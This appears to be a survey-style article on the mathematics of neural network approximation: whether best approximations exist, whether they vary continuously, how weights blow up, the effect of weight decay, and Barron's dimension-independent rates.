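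A bounded sequence of networks need not have a convergent subsequence. For example, spikes of height $\sqrt k$ and width $1/k$ all have $L^2$ norm 1, but no subsequence of them converges. However, adding such a spike to a fixed network raises the squared error by an amount that tends to 1 as $k$ grows, whatever the target. So these spikes cannot persist in a sequence whose errors approach the infimum.

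*Approximative compactness of linear combinations of characteristic functions* (Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt, 2020) extends the theorem from half-spaces to other compact families of regions, such as balls with bounded centres and radii, or polytopes with a limited number of corners. The result depends on each unit taking only the values 0 and 1. Gaussians of equal width with centres between −1 and 1 also form a compact family, but the scaled difference of two Gaussians can approach a derivative as their centres meet, so some targets have no best approximation. The proof does not cover threshold networks in uniform error, because moving a jump even slightly changes the unit's output by 1 somewhere.

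### Two nearest points

A best approximation can exist without varying continuously with the target. Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt (1999) illustrate this in *Approximation by neural networks is not continuous* with the two coordinate axes in the plane. The axes can be thought of as the possible outputs of a network that uses one of two hidden units, $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, with any output weight. The point $(1,1)$ has two nearest points on the axes, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both at distance 1. If the target moves to $(1.01,1)$, the nearest point is $(1.01,0)$. If it moves to $(1,1.01)$, the nearest point is $(0,1.01)$. These two targets are only 0.014 apart, but their nearest points are 1.43 apart.

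The same thing happens with a single threshold unit and the target $2x-1$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The target has two best approximations in $L^2$, both with an error of 0.430. One has height $2/3$ to the right of $x=2/3$, the other has height $-2/3$ to the left of $x=1/3$, and each is zero elsewhere. If the target is raised by a small constant, the only best network is close to the right-hand one, and if it is lowered, the only best network is close to the left-hand one. Raising and lowering the target by 0.01 gives two targets that differ by 0.02 everywhere, but their best networks are 0.55 apart in $L^2$.

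### From non-convexity to a jump

These examples illustrate a general fact about strictly convex norms, which include the $L^p$ norms for $1 < p < \infty$. Under such a norm, any rule that picks a best approximation to each target is discontinuous at every target that has more than one. Suppose $f$ has two best approximations, $a$ and $b$. At every point on the line segment from $a$ to $f$, except $f$ itself, $a$ is the only best approximation. Any other network at least as close to that point would be closer to $f$ than $a$ is, because strict convexity makes the path from that network to $f$ through the point longer than the straight line. This is impossible, since $a$ is a best approximation to $f$. The rule must therefore return $a$ along this segment and, by the same reasoning, $b$ along the segment from $b$ to $f$. The segments meet at $f$, where the rule can return only one network,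 so it is discontinuous there.

A continuous rule is therefore possible only if every target has exactly one best approximation. L. P. Vlasov proved in 1970 that in these norms a set with unique and continuously varying best approximations must be convex, meaning it contains the segment between any two of its members. In the plane, this is because a disc can be inflated in a gap of a non-convex set until it touches the set at two points, and its centre then has two nearest points.

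Sets of threshold networks are not convex, because a network with $n$ units has at most $n$ jumps along a line, but the average of two such networks can have $2n$. Kainen and colleagues conclude that for $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity, no rule for picking the best threshold network is continuous. The argument fails at $p=1$. In *Geometry and topology of continuous best and near best approximations*, Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt approximate points in the plane by points on the two diagonals, measuring distance as the sum of the horizontal and vertical gaps. Some targets then have a whole segment of nearest points, yet a continuous choice exists. This example leaves open whether threshold networks have a continuous choice in $L^1$.

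The 1999 theorem also covers Gaussian and tanh units (tanh is a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1), for which some targets have no best approximation. But the argument applies to every non-convex set, including the set of networks with capped weights, where every target has a best approximation.

Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, extended the result to networks of any depth with any continuous, non-polynomial activation function. The exception is a network that can come arbitrarily close to every target. Such networks are common in practice, because the error is measured only at finitely many training points and a large network can fit any values there. The best outputs at those points are then the data, so they change continuously with the data. Christof and Kowalczyk suggest this continuity as a possible reason why very large networks are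 easier to train, although the weights that produce those outputs may still jump.

Outside this exception, any algorithm that always finds the best network must change its output abruptly in response to tiny changes in some targets, including changes due to noise or rounding. Christof and Kowalczyk expect such targets to be comparatively rare, but how often this would happen is unclear. Their proof does not construct any, and they knew of no explicit example in their setting. For one threshold unit, $2x-1$ is such a target.

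### Lower bounds that assume a continuous choice

Continuity also plays a part in proofs that some functions are hard to approximate. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, asked how small the worst error over a class of functions can be if a scheme describes each function by $n$ numbers that depend continuously on it. Without the continuity requirement, one number would be enough to make the error arbitrarily small, because a single endless curve can pass arbitrarily close to every function in the class, and each function can then be described by a position along the curve.

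The functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose values and slopes are at most 1 in absolute value include those made of $n+1$ side-by-side tents of slope 1 and height $1/(2(n+1))$, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1, with at least one coefficient equal to 1 or −1. The possible lists of coefficients form the surface of a cube in $n+1$ dimensions. By a theorem of Karol Borsuk, any continuous way of assigning $n$ numbers to the points of such a surface gives some pair of opposite points the same numbers. With $n=2$, for example, this means that two opposite points on the Earth always have the same temperature and pressure. The scheme must therefore use the same approximation for some function $g$ of this kind and for $-g$. These two functions differ by $1/(n+1)$ at the top of any tent whose coefficient is 1 or −1, so the uniform error is at least $1/(2(n+1))$ for one of them.

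With nine numbers, no continuous scheme can guarantee an error below 0.05. Recording the function at nine evenly spaced points and joining them with straight lines guarantees an error of at most 0.0625. For functions of $d$ variables with $r$ derivatives, the corresponding lower bound with $n$ numbers is a constant times $n^{-r/d}$, which falls very slowly when $d$ is large.

Kainen and colleagues pointed out that such bounds do not apply to the best network of a given size, because it cannot be chosen continuously. They hoped that this would allow faster convergence, but did not show that it does.

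### Packing many numbers into one weight

Yarotsky (2017), in *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks*, measured the gain for the class of functions just described. ReLU networks with five units per layer and $N$ layers achieve an error of at most a constant times $1/(N\ln N)$, while a continuous choice of weights cannot do better than a constant times $1/N$. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, found a much larger gain. With $W$ weights and a single input, the error can fall like $1/W^2$, so apart from constants, a thousand weights give an error of a millionth instead of a thousandth. With $d$ inputs, the rate improves from $W^{-1/d}$ to $W^{-2/d}$.

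The construction first joins the target's values on a coarse grid, which is a continuous procedure. It then corrects each coarse cell on a much finer grid. With suitable rounding, the correction changes by −1, 0 or 1 unit between neighbouring fine grid points, so the changes can be written as digits 0, 1 or 2 and all stored in a single weight. For example, the changes 1, 0, −1, 1 become the digits 2, 1, 0, 2, which in base 3 represent 65/81, or about 0.802. Later layers recover the digits one at a time by multiplying by 3, reading off the whole part and keeping the remainder. To reach the fastest approximation rate, the depth must grow almost in proportion to the number of weights. The choice of weights is discontinuous because a slight change in the target can change a digit, and changing the first digit by 1 moves the weight by a third.

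Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, extended the result to functions with $r$ derivatives, for which the exponent doubles from $r/d$ to $2r/d$. At the fastest rate, each coding weight holds about $W$ bits. Ignoring constants, a network with 1,000 weights would need 1,000 bits per coding weight, whereas a single-precision number has 32. If each weight has only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, where $\varepsilon$ is the error, the faster rates are no longer possible. The construction uses fewer weights, but it does not reduce the total number of bits comparably. Cohen, DeVore and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Stable Nonlinear Approximation*, therefore require methods to be numerically stable, and relate their best possible error to the class's entropy, which measures how many bits it takes to describe its members to a given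 accuracy.

The gain also depends on the kind of network. In ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, choosing the weights discontinuously cannot improve the exponent. The proof limits how many different yes-or-no patterns such networks can produce, and it does not assume continuity. Kainen and colleagues were right that the 1989 argument does not apply to best approximations, but its conclusion still holds for these networks. *Optimal approximation using complex-valued neural networks* (2023) contains a similar contrast for networks with complex weights. Giving up continuity improves the rate for one specially chosen activation function but, apart from logarithmic factors, not for a more natural one.

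### How much a near-best network loses

In practice a nearly best network is enough, so it matters whether a continuous rule can come close. Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt (2001), in *Continuity of Approximation by Neural Networks in Lp Spaces*, considered networks that choose their hidden units from a finite set, as they do on a computer. They proved that for any continuous rule and any given amount, there is a target on which the rule's error exceeds the smallest possible error by more than that amount. But this gap may be large only because the target is large, since doubling a target doubles all its errors. The ratio of the two errors is more informative.

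For the coordinate axes, a continuous rule can keep the ratio at $\sqrt2$ by sending each point $(a,b)$ with $a\ge b\ge0$ to $(a-b,0)$ and treating the other points symmetrically. The point $(1,1)$ goes to the origin, which is at distance $\sqrt2$ instead of the minimum distance 1, and nearby points go to points near the origin.

With one threshold unit, any continuous rule must, for some target, have an error at least 1.34 times the smallest possible. If this ratio is bounded, the rule must return the target itself whenever the target is a one-unit network. Suppose the target moves in a straight line from the right-hand network of the earlier example to $2x-1$, and then in a straight line to the left-hand network. A one-unit network can change continuously from the first to the second only by becoming constant on the way, so the rule must return a constant for some target on this path. The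 constant closest to $2x-1$ is zero, with an error of 0.577 against the best error of 0.430, which gives a ratio of 1.34. For every other target on the path, even the closest constant gives a larger ratio.

For sums of fixed hidden units, however, DeVore and colleagues proved that a continuous rule can stay within any positive tolerance of the best error, in any norm. Even when the hidden units are adjustable, a continuous choice need not worsen the rate of approximation. They also showed that splines with free knots, which can lack a best approximation, achieve the best rate possible for continuous schemes.

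The jump between best networks is also limited in size, because two networks with error $E$ on the same target are at most $2E$ apart. If the best error on a target is at most 0.01, switching from one best approximation to another changes the function by at most 0.02, although every weight may be different.

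## ReLU networks: the answer depends on depth and on how error is measured

Write $[t]_+$ for $\max(t,0)$, the ReLU. Two ReLU units with nearly equal offsets and large output weights of opposite sign add up to a ramp,

$$f_n(x)=n\,[x+\tfrac1n]_+-n\,[x]_+ ,$$

which is 0 up to $x=-1/n$, climbs in a straight line to 1 at $x=0$, and stays there. As $n$ grows, the ramp steepens towards a step. On the interval from −1 to 1 the two functions differ only on a stretch of length $1/n$, where the gap grows from 0 to 1, so the squared error is $\int_0^{1/n}(nt)^2dt=1/(3n)$. The $L^2$ error is therefore $1/\sqrt{3n}$, which is 0.058 for $n=100$ and 0.0058 for $n=10{,}000$. The uniform error is 1 for every $n$, because just to the left of 0 the ramp is almost at 1 and the step is still at 0.

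ReLU networks are continuous, so none of them equals the step that the ramps approach in $L^2$. The set of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with two or more units is therefore not closed in $L^2$. Petersen and colleagues prove the same in $L^p$ for every finite $p$, for any number of hidden layers, and for every continuous activation function in common use. The ramps do not converge in uniform error, and Petersen and colleagues prove that one-hidden-layer ReLU networks do form a closed set under that measure.

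### Why a uniform limit is still a network

The reason is easiest to follow with one input. The networks in this section also add an adjustable constant to the output. Take a sequence of networks with $m$ units that converges uniformly on an interval. Each unit has a kink, the point where it switches on. Along a subsequence, every kink either converges to a point inside the interval or ends up outside it.

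Suppose several kinks converge to the same point $t$, and their units switch on to the right. To the left of $t$ the group contributes 0, and to the right it contributes the sum of the units' lines, which is also a line. The individual lines may become infinitely steep, as $nx+1$ and $-nx$ do in the ramp, but their sum has to converge because the networks do. So the group's limit is 0 on the left and some line $\alpha x+\beta$ on the right. Uniform convergence rules out a jump at $t$, so this line starts at height 0. The group's limit is therefore the single unit $\alpha\,[x-t]_+$.

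Units that are active to the left of their kink can be handled the same way by writing $[t-x]_+=[x-t]_+-(x-t)$, which adds a straight line. Units with kinks outside the interval also contribute straight lines. The sum of these lines is a single line, which one unit can produce. A unit is available for this because either two units have merged or one has left the interval, so the limit needs no more than $m$ units. With several inputs, the kinks lie along hyperplanes, and Martinet and Bungert extend the argument to this case.

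A closed set in a space of functions need not contain a best approximation to every function in that space. Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2023), in *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?*, knew of no proof that every continuous function has a best uniform approximation among one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of a given size.

### Squared error: a jump never pays

In $L^2$, the step function has no best approximation by two or more ReLU units. This failure depends on the step's jump. *On the existence of optimal shallow feedforward networks with ReLU activation* (Dereich and Kassing, 2023) proves that, for every network size, a best one-hidden-layer network exists if the target is continuous, the error is measured in $L^p$ with $p>1$, and the inputs have a continuous density that is positive on a bounded convex region and zero elsewhere.

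Their proof starts by adding the missing limits to the set. The enlarged set allows ordinary units and also terms that are 0 on one side of a hyperplane and any affine function (a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs) on the other, so these terms may jump at the hyperplane. Each such term counts as two units, because it takes two merging units to approach it. A best approximation exists in the enlarged set by much the same argument as for threshold networks, except that the networks are affine rather than constant on each piece of the input region.

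It remains to show that the best function in the enlarged set has no jump. Take one input and measure heights from the target's value at the jump, so that the function jumps from $a$ to $b$ while the target is close to 0. Suppose that $|a|\ge|b|$. Now replace the jump by a ramp from $a$ to $b$ on a short interval of length $\delta$ just before it. The squared error on that interval was about $\delta a^2$, and it becomes about

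$$\delta\int_0^1\big(a+(b-a)t\big)^2dt=\delta\,\frac{a^2+ab+b^2}{3},$$

which is smaller whenever $a\ne b$. A jump from −1/2 to 1/2, for example, costs $\delta/4$ and the ramp only $\delta/12$. If $|b|$ is larger, the ramp goes just after the jump. Either way the ramp takes two units, exactly what the jump had counted for. The proof for several inputs is longer, partly because the leftover affine terms also have to fit into the available units.

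The gain comes from data close to the jump, so the density there matters. In the general version of the theorem, every hyperplane through the interior of the data's convex hull must contain a point of positive density. Martinet and Bungert draw a region of the plane where this fails. It has two pieces with a gap between them, and the only straight line that separates them touches both. The function that is 1 on the upper piece and 0 on the lower one is continuous on the region. Two-unit networks with steep ramps come arbitrarily close to this function, but none matches it, because a ramp of any positive width cuts into one of the pieces.

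Dereich and Kassing suggest that the existence of an optimum may be one reason for the ReLU's popularity, but this is a guess, because their theorem does not show whether training finds the optimum.

### Finitely many examples

The theorem does not cover a training set, because a training set has no density. But a network's outputs at $P$ data points are a list of numbers, and in finitely many dimensions a closed set contains a nearest point to every target. Le and colleagues prove that the set of possible lists is always closed for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output. A best fit under squared error therefore exists for any finite data set.

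Smooth activation functions have no such guarantee. Lim, Michałek and Qi (2019), in *Best k-layer neural network approximations*, fit a single tanh unit to the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with the targets 0, 2 and 1. The unit's output can only rise or only fall, so the best fit it could approach is 0, 1.5 and 1.5. It gets arbitrarily close to these values as it becomes steeper between 0 and 1, but it can't reach them because tanh is strictly increasing. The same happens for all targets close enough to 0, 2 and 1. A single ReLU unit can produce the values 0, 1.5 and 1.5 exactly, with $1.5-1.5\,[1-x]_+$.

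With two outputs, ReLU networks can fail as well. Lim and colleagues use two inputs, two hidden units and six examples:

| Input | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−4, 0) | (0, 1) |

The networks

$$y_1=[-x_1+(2k+1)x_2]_+-2\,[x_1+(k-1)x_2]_+,\qquad y_2=\tfrac1k\,[x_1+(k-1)x_2]_+$$

get everything right except $y_2$ at the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0), where it is $1/k$ and $2/k$ instead of 0. The total squared error is $5/k^2$, or 0.0005 at $k=100$, where the largest input weight is 201. No network of this size has error 0. An exact fit would force the pair of hidden-unit outputs to move along a straight line over the first five examples, in steps whose lengths are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 : 2. Two ReLUs applied to equally spaced points on a line cannot produce that pattern.

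Away from the data points, these networks do not converge to a continuous function. As $k$ grows, $y_1$ tends to 0 below the horizontal axis and to $3(x_2-x_1)$ above it. The limit jumps along the axis, where five of the six examples lie, so the jump hardly affects the training error. This is consistent with another theorem of Le and colleagues, which shows that the set of functions computed by fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer and any number of outputs is closed in uniform error on a cube. Lim and colleagues could not decide whether ReLU networks fail for a whole region of targets, as tanh networks do, or only for exceptional ones.

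In classification, the usual training error, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the probability the network assigns to the correct class approaches 1. Le and colleagues point out that there is then no optimum even for a single example, whatever the architecture, because some change to the last layer always raises that probability further.

### Networks with missing connections

Engineers often remove most of a network's connections to save memory and computing time, then train the remaining weights. Le and colleagues show that, in networks of any depth, the training problem has no optimum for some patterns of missing connections.

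Their example has equally many inputs, hidden units and outputs. With two of each, the first hidden unit receives both inputs and the second receives only $x_2$; the first output uses only the first hidden unit, and the second output uses both. The target swaps the inputs, giving $(x_2,x_1)$. Large offsets keep the ReLUs switched on over a bounded region, so the units are linear there. The first output must equal $x_2$, so the first hidden unit must ignore $x_1$. Then neither hidden unit depends on $x_1$, so the second output cannot equal $x_1$.

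An approximate solution has the first hidden unit compute $x_2+\varepsilon x_1$ and the second compute $x_2$. The first output is then wrong by only $\varepsilon x_1$, and the second output recovers $x_1$ exactly as the difference of the two units divided by $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, this requires output weights of ±100.

Le and colleagues trained the version with 100 inputs, whose target is the inputs in reverse order, on 100,000 random examples. They used stochastic gradient descent without weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights, and with three strengths of it from 0.0001 to 0.001, running each setting ten times. The weights diverged without weight decay. All three strengths prevented divergence but gave a higher training error. The theory had guaranteed this problem only for some data set of a size exponential in the number of inputs, so it did not guarantee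 divergence with these 100,000 examples.

Such patterns are also common. The same paper applied a fast test to random patterns for two $100\times100$ weight matrices. Every pattern the test flags lacks an optimum for some data, though the test misses some such patterns. When each matrix kept at most 20% of its connections, the test flagged most of the patterns. An exact test exists in principle, but the paper's software did not finish even for the swapping architecture with three inputs.

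### When slopes count too

A Sobolev norm adds the $L^p$ error of the slopes to the $L^p$ error of the values. The energy for which merging Gaussians had no optimum is of this kind, with $p=2$. The ramp has slope $n$ on an interval of length $1/n$, so its root-mean-square slope is $\sqrt n$, and the ramps do not converge in such a norm.

Counting slopes does not help for smooth activation functions, because the difference quotient of two sigmoids converges to the sigmoid's derivative, and the quotient's derivatives of every order converge to those of the limit. In *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces*, Mahan, King and Cloninger (2020) prove that sets of sigmoid and tanh networks are not closed in Sobolev norms of any order, contrary to what Petersen and colleagues had speculated in an early version of their paper. If the activation function has exactly $m$ continuous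 derivatives, the set of networks is not closed in Sobolev norms of order up to at least $m-1$. Mahan and colleagues also find that the weights of the plain difference quotient grow in inverse proportion to the $L^p$ error.

One-hidden-layer ReLU networks behave better. Martinet and Bungert show that if such networks, each with at most $N$ units, converge on average to a function on a bounded, connected region, and the function's slopes are integrable (which excludes jumps), then the function is itself a network with at most $N$ units. So for a broad class of energies with $p>1$, including those used to solve many differential equations, some network has the lowest energy among those with at most $N$ units.

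At $p=1$ the set is still closed, but an optimum can be missing. On the interval from 0 to 1, take the energy

$$\int|u|\,dx+\int|u'|\,dx+2\,|u(1)-u(0)-1| .$$

The ramp $n\,[x-1+1/n]_+$ has energy $1+1/(2n)$. No function has energy 1, because the last two terms add up to at least 1 and the first term is positive for every function except the zero function. The zero function has energy 2.

### Two hidden layers

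Petersen and colleagues conjectured in a 2021 article that ReLU networks of every depth are closed in uniform error. In November 2026 Martinet and Bungert refuted this for networks with two or more inputs, four units in the first hidden layer and six in the second. They disclose that Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, derived the first version of the counterexample by itself, and they then refined it.

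Their limit function $f$ lives on the rectangle $0<x_1<5$, $0<x_2<2$. With $c_1,c_2,c_3=0.1,\,0.2,\,0.3$, it is

$$f=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\Big[x_2-c_j-5[3-x_1]_+-[4-x_1]_+\Big]_++\sum_{j=1}^{3}\Big[x_2-c_j-5[x_1-2]_+-[x_1-1]_+\Big]_+ .$$

The first sum is non-zero only in the right half of the rectangle, and the second sum is its mirror image. Written this way, $f$ needs five first-layer units. Four depend only on $x_1$ and have their kinks on the vertical lines $x_1=1,2,3,4$, and the fifth supplies $x_2$.

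The approximating networks do without the fifth unit by tilting the other four slightly:

$$[x_1-1+2\eta x_2]_+,\quad[x_1-2+\eta x_2]_+,\quad[3-x_1+\eta x_2]_+,\quad[4-x_1+2\eta x_2]_+ .$$

To the right of $x_1=2$, the first two units are active and their difference is exactly $1+\eta x_2$, so subtracting 1 and dividing by $\eta$ gives $x_2$. To the left of $x_1=3$, the last two units supply $x_2$ in the same way. This is the smuggling trick again, in which a later layer amplifies a small multiple of one variable. It requires second-layer weights of $\pm1/\eta$.

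Each half of $f$ gets $x_2$ from the pair of units that is active there. The formula for $x_2$ fails in the other half of the rectangle, but this doesn't affect the output because large terms such as $5[3-x_1]_+$ keep that formula's second-layer units at 0 there. The only remaining error, at most $42\eta$, comes from the slight tilt of the kinks at $x_1=1,2,3,4$. With $\eta=0.001$, the weights reach 1,000 and the uniform error is at most 0.042. The slopes of the networks stay bounded and differ noticeably from those of $f$ only in strips whose width is proportional to $\eta$, so the networks also converge in the Sobolev norm for every finite $p$ as $\eta\to0$.

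No two-hidden-layer network with four first-layer units can equal $f$ exactly. The kinks of $f$ have twelve corners, three on each of the lines $x_1=1,2,3,4$, for example at $(3,1.1)$ and $(4,0.1)$. Three half-lines of kinks meet at each corner. The kinks of a one-hidden-layer network run along complete lines, so no such network equals $f$ near a corner. Near a point that lies on no first-layer kink, the first layer of a two-hidden-layer network is affine, so the network reduces to one hidden layer. If a two-hidden-layer network equals $f$, every corner must therefore lie on the kink line of some first-layer unit.

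Four lines must cover twelve points. A vertical line covers at most three of them, and Martinet and Bungert chose the heights so that any other line covers at most two. If one line were not vertical, the other three would have to cover at least ten points, but they can cover at most nine. So all four lines are vertical, and the first layer, and therefore the whole network, depends only on $x_1$. But $f$ changes with $x_2$ when $x_1>4$. This contradiction arises whatever the size of the second layer.

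This construction produces no jump, and the limit is an ordinary ReLU network with one more unit. Since $f$ is continuous and the networks also approach it in $L^2$, the existence theorem of Dereich and Kassing does not extend to two hidden layers. Martinet and Bungert expect the same failure with more hidden layers but have not proved it. The construction needs a second input direction in which to tilt the units, so it does not work with a single input, and that case remains open.

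### Weights that grow during training

When no best approximation exists, the weights of near-optimal networks grow without bound, even with limited data. Petersen and colleagues keep the architecture fixed and let the number of random examples grow. If the function that predicts best has no best approximation in $L^2$ by networks of that architecture, then the weights of networks that nearly minimize the training error exceed any given bound with probability tending to 1. The number of examples can grow in this way in methods that solve differential equations, because they can generate new examples throughout training.

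These statements concern networks with nearly minimal error, which gradient descent might never reach. *Blow up phenomena for gradient descent optimization methods* (Gallon, Jentzen and Lindner, 2022) studies training on the step for networks with one input and at least two ReLU units. It uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small updates. A path of the flow either diverges or converges to a stationary point. For the step, every stationary point has an error above some positive threshold. The error never increases along a path, so a path that starts below the threshold cannot converge to a stationary point, and its weights diverge.

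The weights can diverge very slowly. Suppose training stays within the family of two-unit ramps centred on the step, with all four input and output weights of size $r$. The ramp then has slope $r^2$ and the squared error is $1/(12r^2)$. Steepest descent within this family gives $r\approx(t/6)^{1/4}$ after training time $t$, so training sixteen times as long doubles the weights and halves the $L^2$ error. Mahan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained smooth networks to match both the values and the slopes of functions that no such network can represent. The error fell quickly while the weights grew slowly, though other targets may need much faster growth.

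Even where an optimum exists, a small error does not mean that the weights are close to the best ones. Petersen and colleagues call this a failure of inverse stability. Three ReLU units can produce the tent

$$g_n(x)=n\,[x+\tfrac1{n^2}]_+-2n\,[x]_++n\,[x-\tfrac1{n^2}]_+ ,$$

which has height $1/n$ and slope $n$. At $n=100$ it is within 0.01 of the zero function everywhere, and the zero function needs no weights other than 0. But the slope of a three-unit network is at most three times the square of its largest weight, so every set of weights that produces this tent includes one of at least 5.8. At $n=10{,}000$ the tent is within 0.0001 of zero, and some weight must be at least 57. Petersen and colleagues worry that training will be slow in such places, because a small error also means small steps and the remaining distance is long. The predictions are already good there.

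### Weight decay

Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ restores an optimum, at a price that the step shows. The four weights of size $r$ add about $4\lambda r^2$ to the squared error of $1/(12r^2)$, and the offsets are too small to matter. The sum is smallest at $r^4=1/(48\lambda)$:

| $\lambda$ | Weights | Width of the ramp | $L^2$ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.8 | 0.069 | 0.076 |
| 0.000001 | 12 | 0.0069 | 0.024 |
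| 0.00000001 | 38 | 0.00069 | 0.0076 |

Reducing $\lambda$ by a factor of 100 lowers the error only by a factor of about 3.2. A smaller $\lambda$ always gives a better fit and larger weights, so there is no natural point at which to stop reducing it.

When an unpenalized optimum exists, the choice of $\lambda$ matters less. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights and offset by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so the best function always has infinitely many sets of weights. Martinet and Bungert show, for one hidden layer and energies of the kind described above, that the norm of the penalized weights is never larger than the smallest norm among the unpenalized optimal weights. As $\lambda$ tends to 0, the penalized weights approach optimal weights with that smallest norm, at least along a subsequence. For two hidden layers and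 the target $f$, the penalized optimum also exists for every $\lambda$, but its weights grow without bound as $\lambda$ tends to 0.

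## How fast the error falls: fixed against adjustable hidden units

Knowing that a closest network of a given size exists is of little use if that network is still far from the target. Girosi and Poggio left open how many hidden units a given accuracy requires. The number depends heavily on whether the units are fixed in advance or adjusted to fit the target.

### The classical rate

We can cut the unit cube in $d$ dimensions into small cubes of side $h$ and approximate the target on each by a polynomial of degree below $s$. By Taylor's theorem, if the target has $s$ bounded derivatives, the error is of order $h^s$. There are $h^{-d}$ small cubes, each with the same number of coefficients, so with $n$ coefficients in total the error falls like $n^{-s/d}$. Girosi and Anzellotti (1995), in *Convergence Rates of Approximation by Translates*, quote the same rate for ordinary polynomials on the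 whole cube and note that no other linear method, meaning no other fixed basis, improves on it.

With one input and one derivative, halving the error takes twice as many coefficients. With 20 inputs and one derivative, it takes $2^{20}$ times as many, about a million, because each input's range must be divided twice as finely. With two derivatives the factor falls to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and with 20 it falls to 2. For a fixed number of derivatives, the factor grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which the mathematician Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. Only smoothness that increases with the dimension compensates for it.

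Adjusting the hidden units doesn't improve the rate for these classes of functions if the network has to depend continuously on the target, because the tent functions gave a lower bound of the same order, $n^{-s/d}$, for every such scheme. Mhaskar and colleagues describe "pre-fabricated" networks that already reach this rate, with hidden units that approximate fixed polynomials and only the output weights depending on the target. The researchers conclude that the curse of dimensionality comes from the class of targets, not the method, so the only way to avoid it is to assume something else about the target.

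### An average of hidden units

One such assumption is that the target is an average of hidden units. For example, let $f(x)$ be the mean of the $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. Draw an input $x_j$ at random and a level $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and take the threshold unit that equals 1 where $x_j\ge t$. For any given $x$, the probability that the unit equals 1 is exactly $f(x)$. If we draw $n$ units in this way and average them, the expected squared error at $x$ is

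$$\frac{f(x)\,(1-f(x))}{n}\le\frac1{4n},$$

so 100 units give a root-mean-square error of at most about 0.05, whether there are two inputs or two thousand. Opinion polls work for the same reason: the accuracy of a poll depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country.

The general statement is a lemma of Bernard Maurey, which Gilles Pisier published in 1981. Suppose that $f$ is an average of functions whose $L^2$ norm is at most $b$, or a limit of such averages. Then for every $n$, some average of $n$ of these functions has a squared error of at most about $(b^2-\|f\|^2)/n$. As in the calculation above, the expected squared error of a random sample has this size, and at least one sample must do as well as the expectation. The lemma also covers output weights of any size and sign. If $f=\sum c_ig_i$ and the absolute values $|c_i|$ add up to $V$, then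 $f$ is an average of the functions $\pm Vg_i$, so the error is at most $Vb/\sqrt n$ when the $g_i$ have norm at most $b$.

With one input variable, random sampling is less accurate than even spacing for the same number of units. A hundred evenly spaced steps approximate $f(x)=x$ with an error of 0.003, while a hundred random ones have an error of about 0.04. But sampling still works when there are too many directions to space the units evenly.

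### Adding one unit at a time

Maurey's argument does not help to find the units. Jones (1992), in *A Simple Lemma on Greedy Approximation in Hilbert Space and Convergence Rates*, obtained the same rate by adding units one by one. If $f_{n-1}$ is the network so far, the next one is

$$f_n=\alpha f_{n-1}+(1-\alpha)\,g,$$

where the designer chooses only the new unit $g$ and the number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The error $f_n-f$ equals $\alpha(f_{n-1}-f)+(1-\alpha)(g-f)$. Its squared norm consists of two squares and a cross term. Averaged over all the units $g$ that make up $f$, the cross term vanishes, because $g-f$ averages to zero. Some unit does at least as well as this average, so the squared errors $e_n=\|f_n-f\|^2$ satisfy

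$$e_n\le\min_\alpha\big[\alpha^2e_{n-1}+(1-\alpha)^2b^2\big],\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\frac1{e_n}\ge\frac1{e_{n-1}}+\frac1{b^2}.$$

Each new unit adds at least $1/b^2$ to the reciprocal of the squared error, so after $n$ units the squared error is at most $b^2/n$.

The unit chosen at each step only needs to bring the squared error within order $1/n^2$ of the smallest possible value, so it does not matter that a closest sigmoid unit may not exist. Finding a good unit is still hard, because the error has many local minima as a function of the unit's weights. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

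### Barron's condition

To use the lemma, one has to know which functions are averages of sigmoid units. Barron's answer uses the target's Fourier transform:

$$f(x)=\int e^{i\omega\cdot x}\hat f(\omega)\,d\omega,\qquad C_f=\int|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega .$$

The wave with frequency $\omega$ and strength $|\hat f(\omega)|$ has a greatest slope of $|\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|$. Barron's condition is that the total of these slopes over all frequencies, $C_f$, is finite.

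Each wave depends on $x$ only through $\omega\cdot x$, so a staircase of steep sigmoids can approximate it, and the heights of the steps add up to no more than the wave's slope times the distance it covers. On a ball of radius $r$, the function $f-f(0)$ is therefore a limit of averages of sigmoid units with output weights of at most $2rC_f$, and the lemma gives a network of $n$ units with

$$\|f-f_n\|\le\frac{2rC_f}{\sqrt n}.$$

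In a note added in proof, Barron removes the factor 2 from the bound by subtracting 1/2 from every unit. The bound holds for any sigmoid and any distribution of the inputs over the ball. For the Gaussian $e^{-|x|^2/2}$, $C_f$ is at most $\sqrt d$, so on a ball of fixed radius the number of units needed to guarantee a given error grows at most in proportion to $d$.

The absolute values of the output weights add up to at most $2rC_f$, so these networks do not rely on pairs of huge output weights that nearly cancel. The input weights have to grow, but for the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-t})$ a size of about $\sqrt n\ln n$, or about 900 for 10,000 units, is enough to keep the rate. Mhaskar and colleagues recall a theorem that if the activation function has more derivatives than the target, the weights cannot all stay bounded while the networks converge uniformly to the target.

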